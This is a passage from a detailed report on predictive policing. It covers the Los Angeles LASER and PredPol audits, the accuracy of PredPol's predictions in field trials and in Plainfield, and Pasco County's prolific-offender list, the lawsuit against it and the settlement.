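This is evidence against the idea that officers constantly pursued everyone on the list, but weaker evidence that the list did little harm. The inspector general's staff could not determine what had prompted about half the entries, including most of the arrests and stops. Few people could have complained about being on the list, because most didn't know they were on it. Letters to listed people made up 7% of the entries, or roughly 160 letters for 637 people, and half the areas that staff visited sent none.

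The search for uses of force also covered only people in the database, not everyone officers met in the LASER zones. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says police killed six men and boys in or near the zones during six months of 2016. The audit did not examine those deaths, so it does not show whether they were connected with the program.

### Parked cars and passing cars

The zones had better record-keeping than the list because most patrol cars carried a device that logged when they entered and left. In 2018 the devices recorded 138,498 hours of police time in the zones, but 51% of those hours came from cars that were not in service. The police defended counting empty parked cars by saying that the sight of one can deter crime.

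Three areas, however, had drawn a zone around a police building, so every car parked there added hours to the total. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General estimated that these cars accounted for up to a third of all the time logged. In-service patrol time came to about 4.6 hours per zone per day, much of it spent answering calls. Officers spent only about half an hour per zone per day on activity they initiated themselves, such as stops.

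Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than the rest of the area in seven of the 13 areas with two years of data, and the same or worse in the other six. Smith's staff could not separate the effect of the patrols from everything else that affects crime, but these results are roughly what one would expect if the zones had made little difference.

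Earlier claims of success came from Justice & Security Strategies, the firm that helped design LASER. It reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012 and credited the program for the drop. Its researchers compared violent crime in Newton and 18 other areas, but Smith's office knew of no later study in Newton or in any of the areas that adopted LASER afterwards.

The audit of PredPol, which Los Angeles was using against car theft and theft from cars, found a similar problem with patrol records. Two systems measured how long officers spent in PredPol's boxes, and their totals differed widely. The system on the Palantir platform relied on officers to enter a code when they arrived and again when they left, while PredPol's own system used the cars' location devices. For the Devonshire area in 2018, the Palantir system recorded 3,877 hours and PredPol's recorded 901. For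 Harbor, the Palantir system recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373.

The Palantir figures alone looked encouraging, since patrol time in the boxes rose by 41% in 2018 and vehicle crime fell by 3%. Because the two systems' figures differed so much, Smith's staff did not analyse the relationship between patrol time and crime further and could not say whether PredPol reduced crime.

The inspector general's office also downloaded PredPol's records of visits for January 2019, when police cars entered 1,359 boxes a total of 24,247 times. About 74% of these visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted under 30 seconds, so most were probably cars driving through. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building. In five cases the system recorded a visit of more than ten hours, although the officers had logged work elsewhere.

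The short visits suggest that PredPol brought little policing to most of the places it picked. They also make it hard to credit the software with any fall in crime, because officers rarely stayed for close to the six minutes an hour that PredPol advised. The audit did not test whether the boxes were in the right places.

### Why the two programs ended a year apart

Smith proposed written rules, an appeal process, dates for each person's time on the list, independent evaluations and regular public reports. He did not recommend closing either program. When the audit came out, the police were already designing a new version of the list. It would have covered only people with a history of serious violence, removed the points for gang membership and police contacts, and dropped the required number of names.

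They never introduced it. On 5 April 2019 Moore told the commissioners in a memo that officers would no longer use the bulletins, and on 9 April the commissioners questioned him about the rest. The next day the police ended LASER altogether. Their spokesman said the data were "inconsistent" and the department wanted to reassess them. Shane Murphy Goldsmith, the commissioner who had proposed the audit, welcomed the decision as an admission that such programs had eroded public trust. The coalition called the decision a victory but wanted to know how the zones had affected residents. Its lawsuit for more records was still awaiting trial.

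The police described the problem as poor record-keeping, which a better-run program might solve, while the coalition objected to the practice itself, however carefully officers kept the records. Public pressure seems to explain the timing better than the data do, since the police suspended the list within weeks of the hearing and closed LASER the day after commissioners challenged them. The audit probably made it harder to bring the list back. Money is a less likely explanation than in Chicago, because the police had still planned to extend LASER to the last five areas in 2019, even though the federal grants were almost spent by September 2018.

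The police kept using PredPol for another year. At the April meeting, Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why they could not suspend it until they had evaluated it, and Moore answered that suspending it would put officers at a disadvantage. Bonner compared the approach to "working on your car as it drives down the highway", according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*.

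In October 2019 the police promised a manual, a unit to oversee their data programs, and periodic reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019). Officers would also stop using computers to log their time in the boxes, which would remove one of the two conflicting records. The coalition presented a letter from more than 400 academics opposing PredPol, but the commissioners approved the changes by 3 votes to 0. Another commissioner, Sandra Figueroa-Villa, had withdrawn from the discussion. Her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from PredPol's maker in 2014, when the company was trying to expand its work with the police, and she had not disclosed the payment at earlier meetings. She said she had taken the money at the mayor's request.

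Moore ended the use of PredPol in a memo dated 15 April 2020, citing the city's financial crisis and a freeze on new contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quoted him as calling it "a hard decision" and reported his projected cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The audit a year earlier said the department received the software free, so he was presumably referring to a future charge. Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that community organizing was the real cause.

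The budget is a more convincing explanation for the timing than the campaign. Six months earlier, the same campaign had failed to persuade the commissioners to drop PredPol, and Moore had defended it throughout. But Khan may be right that the campaign made the program easier to cut. The police had used the software for more than eight years and still had to pay for it, but they could not show that it had reduced crime.

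## How accurate were PredPol's predictions, and who could check?

The Los Angeles audit measured how long officers stayed in PredPol's boxes, but not how often crime happened there. The company's founders tested that in field trials with police in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, between 2011 and 2013. A decade later, journalists tested predictions they had found on an unprotected server. The company was closing by the time they published the results.

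### How the formula picks boxes

Statisticians call PredPol's aftershock formula self-exciting because each event raises the chance of another. It suits burglary because one burglary is often followed by another nearby.

Suppose a box averages one background crime every 100 days, so its background rate (μ) is 0.01 crimes per day. Each crime sets off an average of 0.2 further crimes (θ), and this effect fades at a rate of 0.1 per day (ω). A burglary today then adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 crimes per day, which triples the box's rate to 0.03. A week later, about half of that increase remains, so the rate is about 0.02.

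The software estimates these numbers every day from the past 365 days of crime reports. It starts with a guess and calculates the probability that each crime was a background event or an aftershock of a specific earlier crime. It then updates the guess. The new θ is the share of crimes that look like aftershocks, the new ω is one divided by their average delay, and μ comes from the remaining crimes. The software repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing much. It then ranks the boxes by risk and maps the top ones for each shift, usually 20 in the trials.

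### The founders' field trials

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared this method with police crime analysts' predictions. Each day the algorithm and an analyst separately chose the same number of boxes. In Kent, officers saw neither set, so patrols could not affect the result. In Los Angeles, a random draw decided which set officers received for the next 24 hours, and the two kinds of map looked identical. The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions for a combined 510 days.

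The table shows the share of targeted crimes that fell inside the boxes when officers were not using them. These crimes were mainly burglary and vehicle crime, with some other offences in Kent.

| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The algorithm beat the analyst in all three places, by margins unlikely to be due to chance. Its large lead over random boxes in Kent is less impressive than it looks, because the two Kent districts are more than ten times the size of Southwest and include a lot of countryside, where a random box will contain almost no crime.

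These figures are shares of crime, not hit rates. A hit rate is the share of predictions followed by a matching crime, and it can be estimated from the same data. In Southwest, during the founders' own successful trial, the algorithm placed about 4,680 boxes over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them. Its hit rate was therefore about 1%, compared with about 0.4% for the analyst.

Much of the algorithm's advantage probably came from choosing the same places day after day. In Southwest, 97% of its boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's. The Los Angeles analysts relied on the past few days' crimes, while the algorithm mostly returned to places with a long history of them. A simple map of the past year's crime would also pick out those places, but the trial compared the algorithm only with maps of the past three and seven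 days. In a Baltimore simulation, Semsar and colleagues found PredPol's method more accurate than ordinary hot-spot mapping, so the formula may add something, though the field trial doesn't show how much.

### What the 7.4% reduction rests on

The trial's best-known result is that patrols using the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%. Mohler and colleagues got this figure by comparing each day's crime with the number of minutes officers spent in the boxes, not by comparing days with and without predictions. On algorithm days, every extra 1,000 minutes was associated with about one fewer crime. At the average amount of patrol, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week in a division that would otherwise have had about 58. The equivalent estimate for the analysts' maps was a 3.5% reduction, which could have been due to chance.

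The random draw determined which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there in their free time, and they had less of it on days with more crime. Some of the link between more patrol and less crime could therefore exist because quiet days gave officers more time to patrol.

Total crime on algorithm days and analyst days is a safer comparison, because the days were assigned at random, and the totals were almost the same. The Foothill division recorded 346 crimes on 62 algorithm days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 a day with the algorithm and 8.9 with the analyst. (The published counts for Southwest leave out some shifts.) A trial of this size could easily miss a real difference of a few per cent, so the algorithm may still have helped. But Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the trial, conceded in 2018 that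 the data were not precise enough to conclude that the algorithm reduced crime more than the analysts did.

The people running the trial also had a stake in the result. Five of the seven researchers owned shares in PredPol, including George Mohler and Jeffrey Brantingham, who co-founded the company. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police. The paper discloses all this, and the blind, randomised design limited anyone's ability to bias the comparison. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a university research centre's catalogue of policing studies, rates the trial "very rigorous" and "effective". "Very rigorous" seems fair for the test of accuracy, but "effective" is a generous description of the effect on crime.

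A later randomised experiment in Philadelphia had the same problem of scale. Ratcliffe (2020) reported less property crime where marked cars patrolled predicted areas, but each area was a 150-metre box with so few crimes that even a large effect was hard to distinguish from chance.

### What happened to arrests

The 2018 follow-up is better known for finding no significant change in the racial make-up of arrests, but it also found that arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on days when officers used the algorithm's maps. Arrests across each division did not rise.

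Brantingham and colleagues attributed the increase to the greater amount of crime in the algorithm's boxes. Arrests per crime were about the same for both kinds of map in two divisions, and lower for the algorithm in Foothill, at 8.5% against 14.9%. That reasonably answers the charge that the maps made officers quicker to arrest people. But the maps seem to have concentrated arrests in a few blocks, many of which appeared on the maps day after day. The study did not count stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and Semsar and colleagues point out that it did not examine where police would concentrate after long use of the algorithm.

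### Predictions on an unprotected server

For years, the founders and their customers were almost the only people who could compare the predictions with other data. That changed by accident after the protests against police violence in the summer of 2020, when Dhruv Mehrotra, a data journalist at the technology site Gizmodo, built a search engine for police records. According to The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), he first searched it for "PredPol".

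The search led Mehrotra to a page on the Los Angeles police website with links to prediction reports. The reports were stored on an Amazon server that did not require a password. He found reports for dozens of other police departments by altering the web addresses, and downloaded them all. He and The Markup then worked on the data together.

The server held about 7.8 million predictions for 70 customers. Some customers were not police, and one used the software to predict oil theft in Venezuela. The journalists kept only American police and sheriff's departments with at least six months of predictions, which left 38 departments. For 20 of these, they also removed predictions dated outside the period when the department said it had used the software. The final set contained 5.9 million predictions from February 2018 to January 2021.

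Few of the people living in PredPol's prediction boxes could have known about them. Campaigners in at least six cities told The Markup they had not known about the software. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not confirm that it was a customer.

### Who lived in the predicted areas

The 2021 analysis measured where the predictions fell, not whether they were right. The Markup matched each box to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions. It then compared the residents of the most-targeted and least-targeted 5% of block groups with those of the jurisdiction as a whole.

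In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most-targeted areas had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole, and in 27 they had a larger share of poorer households. The least-targeted areas had a larger share of white residents in 28. In an extreme case in Elgin, Illinois, the software made 2,900 predictions in 29 months for one low-income housing complex, and 154 for a mostly white area four miles away.

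Across all block groups, the pattern was weaker. On a scale from −1 to 1, the number of predictions typically had a correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of the population and −0.26 with the white share. Block groups are also much larger than the boxes, so the analysis linked a prediction for a shopping-centre car park to the people living around it. The journalists also looked at single blocks in 135 areas where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of these areas, the targeted blocks had an even higher concentration of Black and Latino residents than the area around them.

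PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica earlier that year. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that one Texas department had created too many shifts, which multiplied its predictions, and that the files included test reports for at least 20 former customers. The journalists had already removed reports dated outside the periods when departments used the software. They offered to let him check those dates, but he offered them free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the analysis. They declined, and he stopped replying.

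MacDonald's main defence was that residents reported more crime in the areas with more boxes. If poorer neighbourhoods suffer more burglary and assault, an accurate forecast will send more patrols there, and a comparison with census data can't separate that from bias. But reports exaggerate the differences between neighbourhoods, because white victims of violent crime are less likely than Black or Latino victims to report it, according to federal surveys. Four departments were also using the software to predict drug offences, and records of these depend heavily on where officers look. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug predictions. MacDonald said the company advised against this but left the choice to its customers, while Piscataway's police chief did not remember that advice.

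The founders had found a disparity themselves. In a 2018 study of Indianapolis, a team led by one of them estimated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The team also designed a version that reduced the gap but was less accurate. MacDonald told the journalists that the company did not adopt it because it would have reduced protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. The company did not send the study to its customers either.

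### The test in Plainfield

In 2023, The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* examined the accuracy of PredPol's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The software made 23,760 predictions there between 25 February and 18 December 2018, or 80 a day. Over the same 297 days, police recorded 336 crimes of the types it was predicting, or just over one a day.

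The Markup's journalists removed 129 predictions because officers had visited the predicted box during the shift. They counted each of the remaining 23,631 as a hit if police recorded a crime of the predicted type in the box during the roughly 11-hour shift. Because the company's boxes varied slightly in size and position, the journalists used boxes of 600 by 600 feet. These were 44% larger in area than the official boxes, which favoured the software.

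Fewer than 100 predictions were hits, a rate below 0.5%. For robbery and aggravated assault, which the software predicted together, 32 of 5,722 predictions were hits, or 0.6%. For burglary, the rate was 0.1%.

### What random boxes would have scored

The Markup concluded that the software did slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map". Readers can check this using the published figures. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or about 465 times the area of a 600-foot box. Police recorded 139 robberies and aggravated assaults in 297 days, or about 0.22 per shift. A randomly placed box would therefore have had about a 0.05% chance of a hit (0.22 ÷ 465). The table shows the same calculation for burglary, along with the highest score possible if every crime had fallen inside a different prediction.

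| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions made | 5,766 | 10,141 |
| Crimes recorded | 139 | 116 |
| Crimes predicted | 20 | 8 |
| Actual hit rate | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Hit rate of random boxes | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Hit rate if each crime matched one prediction | 2.4% | 1.1% |

(The 32 hits for robbery and assault came from only 20 crimes because some predictions overlapped.)

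The software was about 12 times as good as chance at predicting robbery and assault, so comparing it to throwing darts is unfair. It was only about twice as good as chance for burglary. It correctly predicted eight burglaries, while randomly placed boxes would have predicted about four, a difference almost small enough to be due to luck. Burglary was also the most common type of prediction in Plainfield and one of the crimes the founders had designed the method to predict.

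The last row explains much of the low hit rate. With 80 predictions and about one relevant crime a day, nearly all the predictions had to be wrong, however good the formula was. The median for the other 37 jurisdictions was even higher, at 107 predictions a day, and Niles, Illinois, with half Plainfield's population, averaged 231.

A low hit rate therefore does not prove that the boxes were in the wrong places. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), which reports the Pittsburgh field experiment, recommends judging a model first by whether its hot spots capture a meaningful share of all crime. In Plainfield, PredPol's boxes contained 14% of robberies and aggravated assaults, and 10% of all the crimes the software was meant to predict. Those are respectable results for boxes that covered a small part of the city.

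Outperforming random boxes is easy, though, because any officer knows that some streets have more crime than others. A fairer test would compare the predictions with a map of last year's crimes or with the officers' own guesses, but the Plainfield analysis does neither. Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. The Markup published its data and code, so anyone can now rerun the analysis.

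The hit rate does show how little a single prediction was worth. Police in Plainfield would have had to cover about 180 robbery-and-assault boxes for a whole shift to be present for one matching crime. If they had followed PredPol's advice and spent six minutes an hour in each box, they would have had to cover about 1,800. A prediction this weak may help a commander choose between two patrol routes, but it gives an officer almost no reason to suspect anyone in the box.

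### Could patrols have prevented the predicted crimes?

PredPol's makers could attribute any low hit rate to deterrence. If officers go to a box and their presence deters a burglar, a correct prediction will look like a mistake. This makes the software hard to test wherever police act on its predictions, which is why the journalists did not attempt an accuracy test in 2021.

The objection barely applies in Plainfield, because officers visited only 0.5% of the boxes. The journalists excluded those boxes from their analysis, and including them barely changed the results. The founders' own trial also suggests that deterrence has a modest effect on accuracy. In Southwest, the share of crimes inside the algorithm's boxes was 4.7% when officers did not have the maps and 3.9% when they did, a difference too small to turn a good hit rate into a terrible one.

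A better objection is that the test could count only crimes that Plainfield's police recorded. A federal survey published in 2019 found that victims reported 41% of violent crimes. If the unreported robberies and assaults followed the same pattern as the reported ones, the true hit rate would still have been low, at about 1.4% instead of 0.6%.

### Why only one department could be tested

The server supplied the predictions, but the journalists also needed crime reports and patrol records. PredPol's own software collected all three. The journalists sent more than 100 public records requests to 43 agencies, and nearly all refused to release the patrol records. Many said they had stopped using PredPol and could no longer get into the system that held them. A department that cancelled its contract could therefore lose the evidence of whether the product had worked.

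Portage, Michigan, supplied two days of patrol records out of nearly three years. Plainfield supplied records for the whole period, but they showed only 129 visits to predicted locations, so The Markup assumed they were incomplete and set them aside. Plainfield's police did not explain until the end of the 2021 investigation that the records were right. They said they had bought the software and sent it their crime reports, but had rarely, if ever, used it to direct patrols, and that the visits were coincidences from officers driving around a small city.

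Plainfield was a good place to test the forecasts because the police had ignored them. For the same reason, it provides no evidence about what happens when officers follow them. It is also a single small city, and the company had warned Elgin that its software might not work well where there was little crime.

Plainfield stopped using the product around the start of 2019, long before the test. The first year had cost $20,500. Captain David Guarino told The Markup that the police got rid of it because they hardly used it, and that the money might have been better spent on a summer mentoring scheme. The company's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. Guarino did not know of the incident. Even if it happened, a system that makes 80 predictions a day will occasionally have a striking success.

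### How the company closed

Other customers had been leaving for similar reasons. In 2014, a police lieutenant in Milpitas, California, called the software "time consuming and impractical" in an internal evaluation. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they did not need to pay to learn that a shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. Kent's police also stopped using it. By late 2021, only 15 of the 38 American departments in the journalists' data were still customers, and two of those said they no longer used the software. Of the departments that answered questions about the findings, only Elgin's expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities, and it had already stopped using the software in January 2020.

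The company was moving away from prediction. In 2022, it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three packages. Only the most expensive included automated daily patrol guidance, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

In autumn 2023, Wired reported that Geolitica would shut down at the end of the year. SoundThinking, formerly called ShotSpotter, had hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code that made the crime predictions.

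The Plainfield results came out about a week after Wired's report, so they cannot have caused the closure. Geolitica did not announce the closure on its website or explain it to The Markup. The most plausible reason is the loss of customers, and the 2021 investigation may have made new customers harder to find. But most of the departments that gave a reason for leaving said the software was not useful or cost too much. They concluded this without seeing its hit rate.

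## How did reporters and lawsuits expose programs in Florida and New Orleans?

Pasco County, Florida, had no inspector general with the power to examine police files, as Chicago and Los Angeles did. Its sheriff, Chris Nocco, is elected and does not answer to a civilian commission. Residents knew that he was trying to predict crime, but not what his deputies were doing to the people on his list. Newspaper reporters investigated the program in 2020, and four residents then challenged it in federal court. In New Orleans, hardly anyone outside the mayor's office and the police knew about the program until 2018, when a journalist revealed that the police had been using software from Palantir, whose product Los Angeles also used, for about six years.

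### How Pasco chose its "prolific offenders"

The Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Intelligence-Led Policing Manual* (2018) says the office adopted "intelligence-led policing" in 2011, the year Nocco took over. He promoted it in his 2012 election campaign. By 2020 the program had its own 30-person section and a budget of $2.8 million, according to *Targeted*, the Tampa Bay Times' main investigation.

The list of people began in autumn 2015. Every three months, a computer scored people on their criminal records. They got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Other events would "enhance" a score by an amount the manual didn't specify. These included missing a court date, violating probation and appearing in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Someone with one arrest who kept calling the police about a violent relative could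 therefore raise their own score.

Analysts then reviewed the results by hand and labeled about 100 people "prolific offenders". With commanders, they also chose "Top 5" offenders and "district targets", for whom the manual gave no criteria.

The sheriff's office said the algorithm prevented bias because it was "faceless, nameless" and considered only criminal history. But the final choice depended on human judgment. By the office's own account, in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, "only a handful" of the people who met the scoring criteria received the label, after an analyst had considered their effect on crime in the district. The office also said it had an internal audit process to make sure the right people were on the list, but when reporters asked for copies of the audits, it replied that there were no documents.

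### What deputies did at people's homes

Deputies visited the people on the list for "prolific offender checks". The office's written policies required at least one check a month but did not specify how many deputies should go, at what time of day, or how they should behave, according to the Pasco Sheriff's Office's *Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023).

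Dispatch records showed more than 12,500 checks in five years. If about 100 people were on the list at any time, monthly visits to each would have totaled only about 6,000. The visits were unevenly spread, with more than ten at each of about 200 addresses. Deputies went to the home of one 15-year-old boy at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. His only charges at the time came from sneaking into carports with a friend and stealing motorized bicycles, and he already had a state probation officer.

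Many visits were polite, but families who refused to cooperate could be fined. Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told the Tampa Bay Times that his team looked for violations of the county's property rules and would "take a tape measure and measure the grass". One mother was fined $2,500 for keeping chickens in her backyard. Rodgers said his captain told him to make the visits aggressive enough that people would want to move away, and another former deputy described the order as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue."

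The visits also led to arrests of relatives. Rodgers recalled looking through a window and seeing a teenager from the list with a friend who was smoking a cigarette. The boys refused to come out, and the listed boy's father, Robert Jones, would not make them. "We couldn't get the kids," Rodgers said. "So we arrested the dad." Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Jones later moved his family out of the county.

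### How the newspaper built its case

The Tampa Bay Times began its investigation in late 2019. Through public records requests, it obtained the 2016 and 2018 manuals, a sample of daily intelligence emails, and four presentations by the analysts. In November the sheriff's office estimated that producing the list would take three hours, but by January it had not released it, and the newspaper brought in its lawyers. The newspaper eventually received 946 names covering almost five years, along with the dispatch records of the checks.

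The office refused to say when it had added each person, so the reporters could not tell who had been a child when listed. They matched the names against jail bookings, bought state criminal histories, and excluded anyone arrested after turning 18. That left 88 people who must have been minors when the office listed them. Interviews identified seven more, bringing the total to 10% of the list. People under 18 made up about 7.5% of arrests in the county. The method misses anyone listed as a child and arrested again as an adult, so 10% is a minimum.

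The reporters also paid more than $2,000 for body-camera footage and police reports. They visited dozens of the addresses that deputies had checked most often and interviewed 24 families. Twenty-one described deputies pounding on their doors at all hours. Two parents had no complaints and were glad of the help, and another was surprised but not bothered.

Six former deputies and department leaders described the program. The three whom the newspaper named most prominently had a motive to criticise the sheriff's office, because they were suing it over how they had lost their jobs. The office called them "disgruntled former employees", but body-camera footage supported some of what they said. In a 2016 recording, a deputy told Tammy Heilman, whose son was on the list, that the office wanted deputies to enforce "every single violation" against people in households where someone was committing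 crimes.

The reporters chose the most-visited homes, which was a good way to find the worst treatment but could not show what a typical person on the list experienced. The sheriff's office raised this objection but supported it with a flawed calculation. It divided the seven people who had told the reporters about code citations or threats of them by 12,000 checks to get 0.06%, even though the checks were repeated visits to a much smaller number of homes and the reporters had not contacted everyone on the list.

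### The sheriff's defence

Nocco declined to be interviewed, but his office sent the newspaper more than 30 pages of statements. It mainly argued that property crime had fallen by 35.6% from 2011 to 2019, and residential burglary by 74.4%, and said it would "not apologize" for that.

The sheriff's figures started four years before the list did, so the list cannot have caused all of the fall in property crime. Property crime had also fallen at similar rates in the areas of the seven largest nearby police agencies. The sheriff's office replied that many of those agencies also used intelligence-led policing. When the Tampa Bay Times asked the agencies, the Hillsborough County sheriff's office said it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them. Four others said they did not use algorithms to choose people for attention.

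The office said it had developed its scoring using recommendations from Jerry Ratcliffe, the criminologist who ran the Philadelphia patrol experiment, and that it was still working with him. Ratcliffe told the newspaper that his involvement had been a two- or three-day training course in 2013.

### The secret list of schoolchildren

In November 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed a second list, of 420 children who the manual said could "fall into a life of crime". It drew on three sets of records:

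- The school district supplied grades, attendance and disciplinary records.
- The state's child-welfare database showed which children had suffered abuse or witnessed violence at home.
- The sheriff's own files recorded custody disputes, runaways, curfew violations and friendships.

The system rated each child in 16 categories as "on track", "at risk", "off track" or "critical". Getting one D on a report card, missing school three times in a quarter or having a parent go to prison was enough for an "at risk" rating. The schools it covered had more than 30,000 students.

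The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and other help, such as fishing trips and clothes. It also said the list was meant to find children at risk of becoming victims or harming themselves. The manual did not mention those aims, but in five places it described finding likely future criminals. It also encouraged school deputies to use their relationships with students to gather information for investigations.

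The office did not tell the children or their parents. The schools superintendent, Kurt Browning, said he had not known deputies were using the data this way, although his district gave them access to it. He told the newspaper he was not concerned. Because the office would not release this list, the reporters could not check who was on it or how deputies treated them. Civil rights groups later sued for the demographic data, without names, and were appealing in June 2024, according to Southern Legal Counsel's *Civil Rights Organizations File Appeal in Case Involving Pasco County's Predictive Policing* (2024).

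### A federal review of the wrong list

The newspaper's findings also reached the US Justice Department, which had awarded the sheriff's office a grant in 2018 for two newer lists of violent and drug offenders. The department stopped the work and paid for an outside review. In *An Assessment of the Pasco County Sheriff's Office's Focused Deterrence Strategy*, Taniguchi and Hoogesteyn (2022) found that nearly 75% of the people on the newer lists had no recorded stops or arrests while they were listed. They found no evidence that being listed led to more stops or arrests.

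This result was favourable to the newer lists, but the review did not cover the original list that reporters had written about. The newer lists excluded anyone under 18, and people on them were supposed to be offered services. The reviewers also relied on stops and arrests that deputies had recorded, but Rodgers said his team had not always logged its visits. The review therefore revealed less about the original program than the reporters did, even though it had full access to the office's staff and data and they had to fight for a list of names.

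### What the lawsuit claimed

On 10 March 2021, six months after the first article, four residents sued Nocco in his official capacity. Dalanea Taylor had been on the list, and Heilman, Jones and Darlene Deegan each had a son on it. The Institute for Justice, a nonprofit law firm, represented them. Its *Plaintiffs' Complaint for Damages, Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) accused the sheriff's office of punishing people for crimes they "have not yet committed and may never commit".

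To win, the plaintiffs had to show that the sheriff's office's own policy, or a custom widespread enough to amount to one, had caused the violations. Under American law, a local government body is not liable just because individual employees broke the law. The sheriff's lawyers argued that deputies had no written instructions to harass anyone, and that a few bad visits among hundreds did not make a custom.

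Judge Steven Merryday decided in August 2024 which claims could go to trial. The table combines his ruling (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2024) with earlier decisions recorded in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*.

| Constitutional claim | What the residents argued | Result before trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable search and seizure (Fourth Amendment) | Deputies came to their homes without a warrant or consent and would not leave | Could go to trial |
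| Family association (First Amendment) | Deputies punished parents for what their children did | Could go to trial for the three parents, but not for Taylor, whose claim concerned a family friend |
| Fair procedure (Fourteenth Amendment) | Nobody gave them formal notice of the listing or a way to challenge it | Could go to trial |
| Substantive due process (Fourteenth Amendment) | The government may not punish people for a relative's guilt | The sheriff won |
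| Equal protection (Fourteenth Amendment) | Deputies singled out listed families for arbitrary enforcement | Dismissed in March 2022 |

Merryday ruled that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, but found enough conflicting evidence to require a trial on whether deputies had carried them out unconstitutionally. He also barred Heilman from suing over her 2016 and 2018 arrests, because she had pleaded guilty and a win would have implied that her convictions were invalid.

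Jones almost lost his case because the program was secret. The sheriff argued that Jones had sued too late, since the events were more than four years old. Jones swore that he had not known about the program until 2020. The sheriff replied that a deputy had warned Jones in 2015 that his son's crimes would not be tolerated. Merryday said that this warning did not necessarily tell Jones about the policy, and left the dispute for trial.

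### What the lawyers found

The lawsuit gave the residents' lawyers access to internal documents that the newspaper had not obtained. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an announcement by the Institute for Justice, quoted a deputy's email saying "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". In a performance review, another deputy listed helping to get people evicted from thirteen addresses as his main achievement, and his supervisor praised him. The lawyers also obtained hundreds of hours of body-camera footage, including a recording of a deputy telling a colleague that they would "keep on harassing them, every single day".

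One side chose these excerpts, but they matter because they came from serving deputies rather than former employees with a grievance. The eviction review also suggests that at least one supervisor approved of driving people out, which makes the practice harder to dismiss as one deputy's misconduct.

Some of the evidence also helped the sheriff. Merryday noted that deputies had often gone to the homes because someone had called about a crime, sometimes to report a family member. Deegan had once called about her own son. Some recordings showed residents cooperating and apparently at ease. A newspaper story built around the worst encounters would tend to leave these visits out, but a trial would have had to weigh them.

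### When did the program stop?

In March 2023 the Pasco Sheriff's Office told the court that it had stopped producing the list a year earlier. Deputies made 75 checks in January 2021, 20 that April, one that December, and two in all of 2022. The office said it stopped because the list took up too much of the analysts' time and because the county had a growing fentanyl problem, with about 135 overdoses a month.

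The residents' lawyers pointed out that the steepest fall came after the lawsuit, but Merryday warned against assuming that the lawsuit caused it. The decline probably began earlier, since the newspaper's total of 12,500 checks in five years averages about 200 a month, and there were only 75 in January 2021. The September 2020 investigation is a likely reason, though the pandemic may also have reduced visits.

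The office did not present the change as an admission of failure. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reported that a spokeswoman was still defending intelligence-led policing in 2022. In January 2023 the office introduced a new category, "focused offenders", without scoring or random checks. It said that deputies needed reasonable suspicion of a specific crime to put someone in this category. Heilman swore that two deputies came to check on her son after that. Merryday refused to treat the matter as closed, partly because a sheriff can reverse his own policy at any time.

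### Did the sheriff admit breaking the law?

The two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), a sheriffs' insurance fund paid the four residents $105,000 in total. The sheriff promised not to bring back the list, the repeated visits without suspicion, or anything "substantially similar". The court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

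Wilson wrote that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution in three ways. The sheriff's office called the settlement "strictly a financial decision" and said it concerned only four people, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*.

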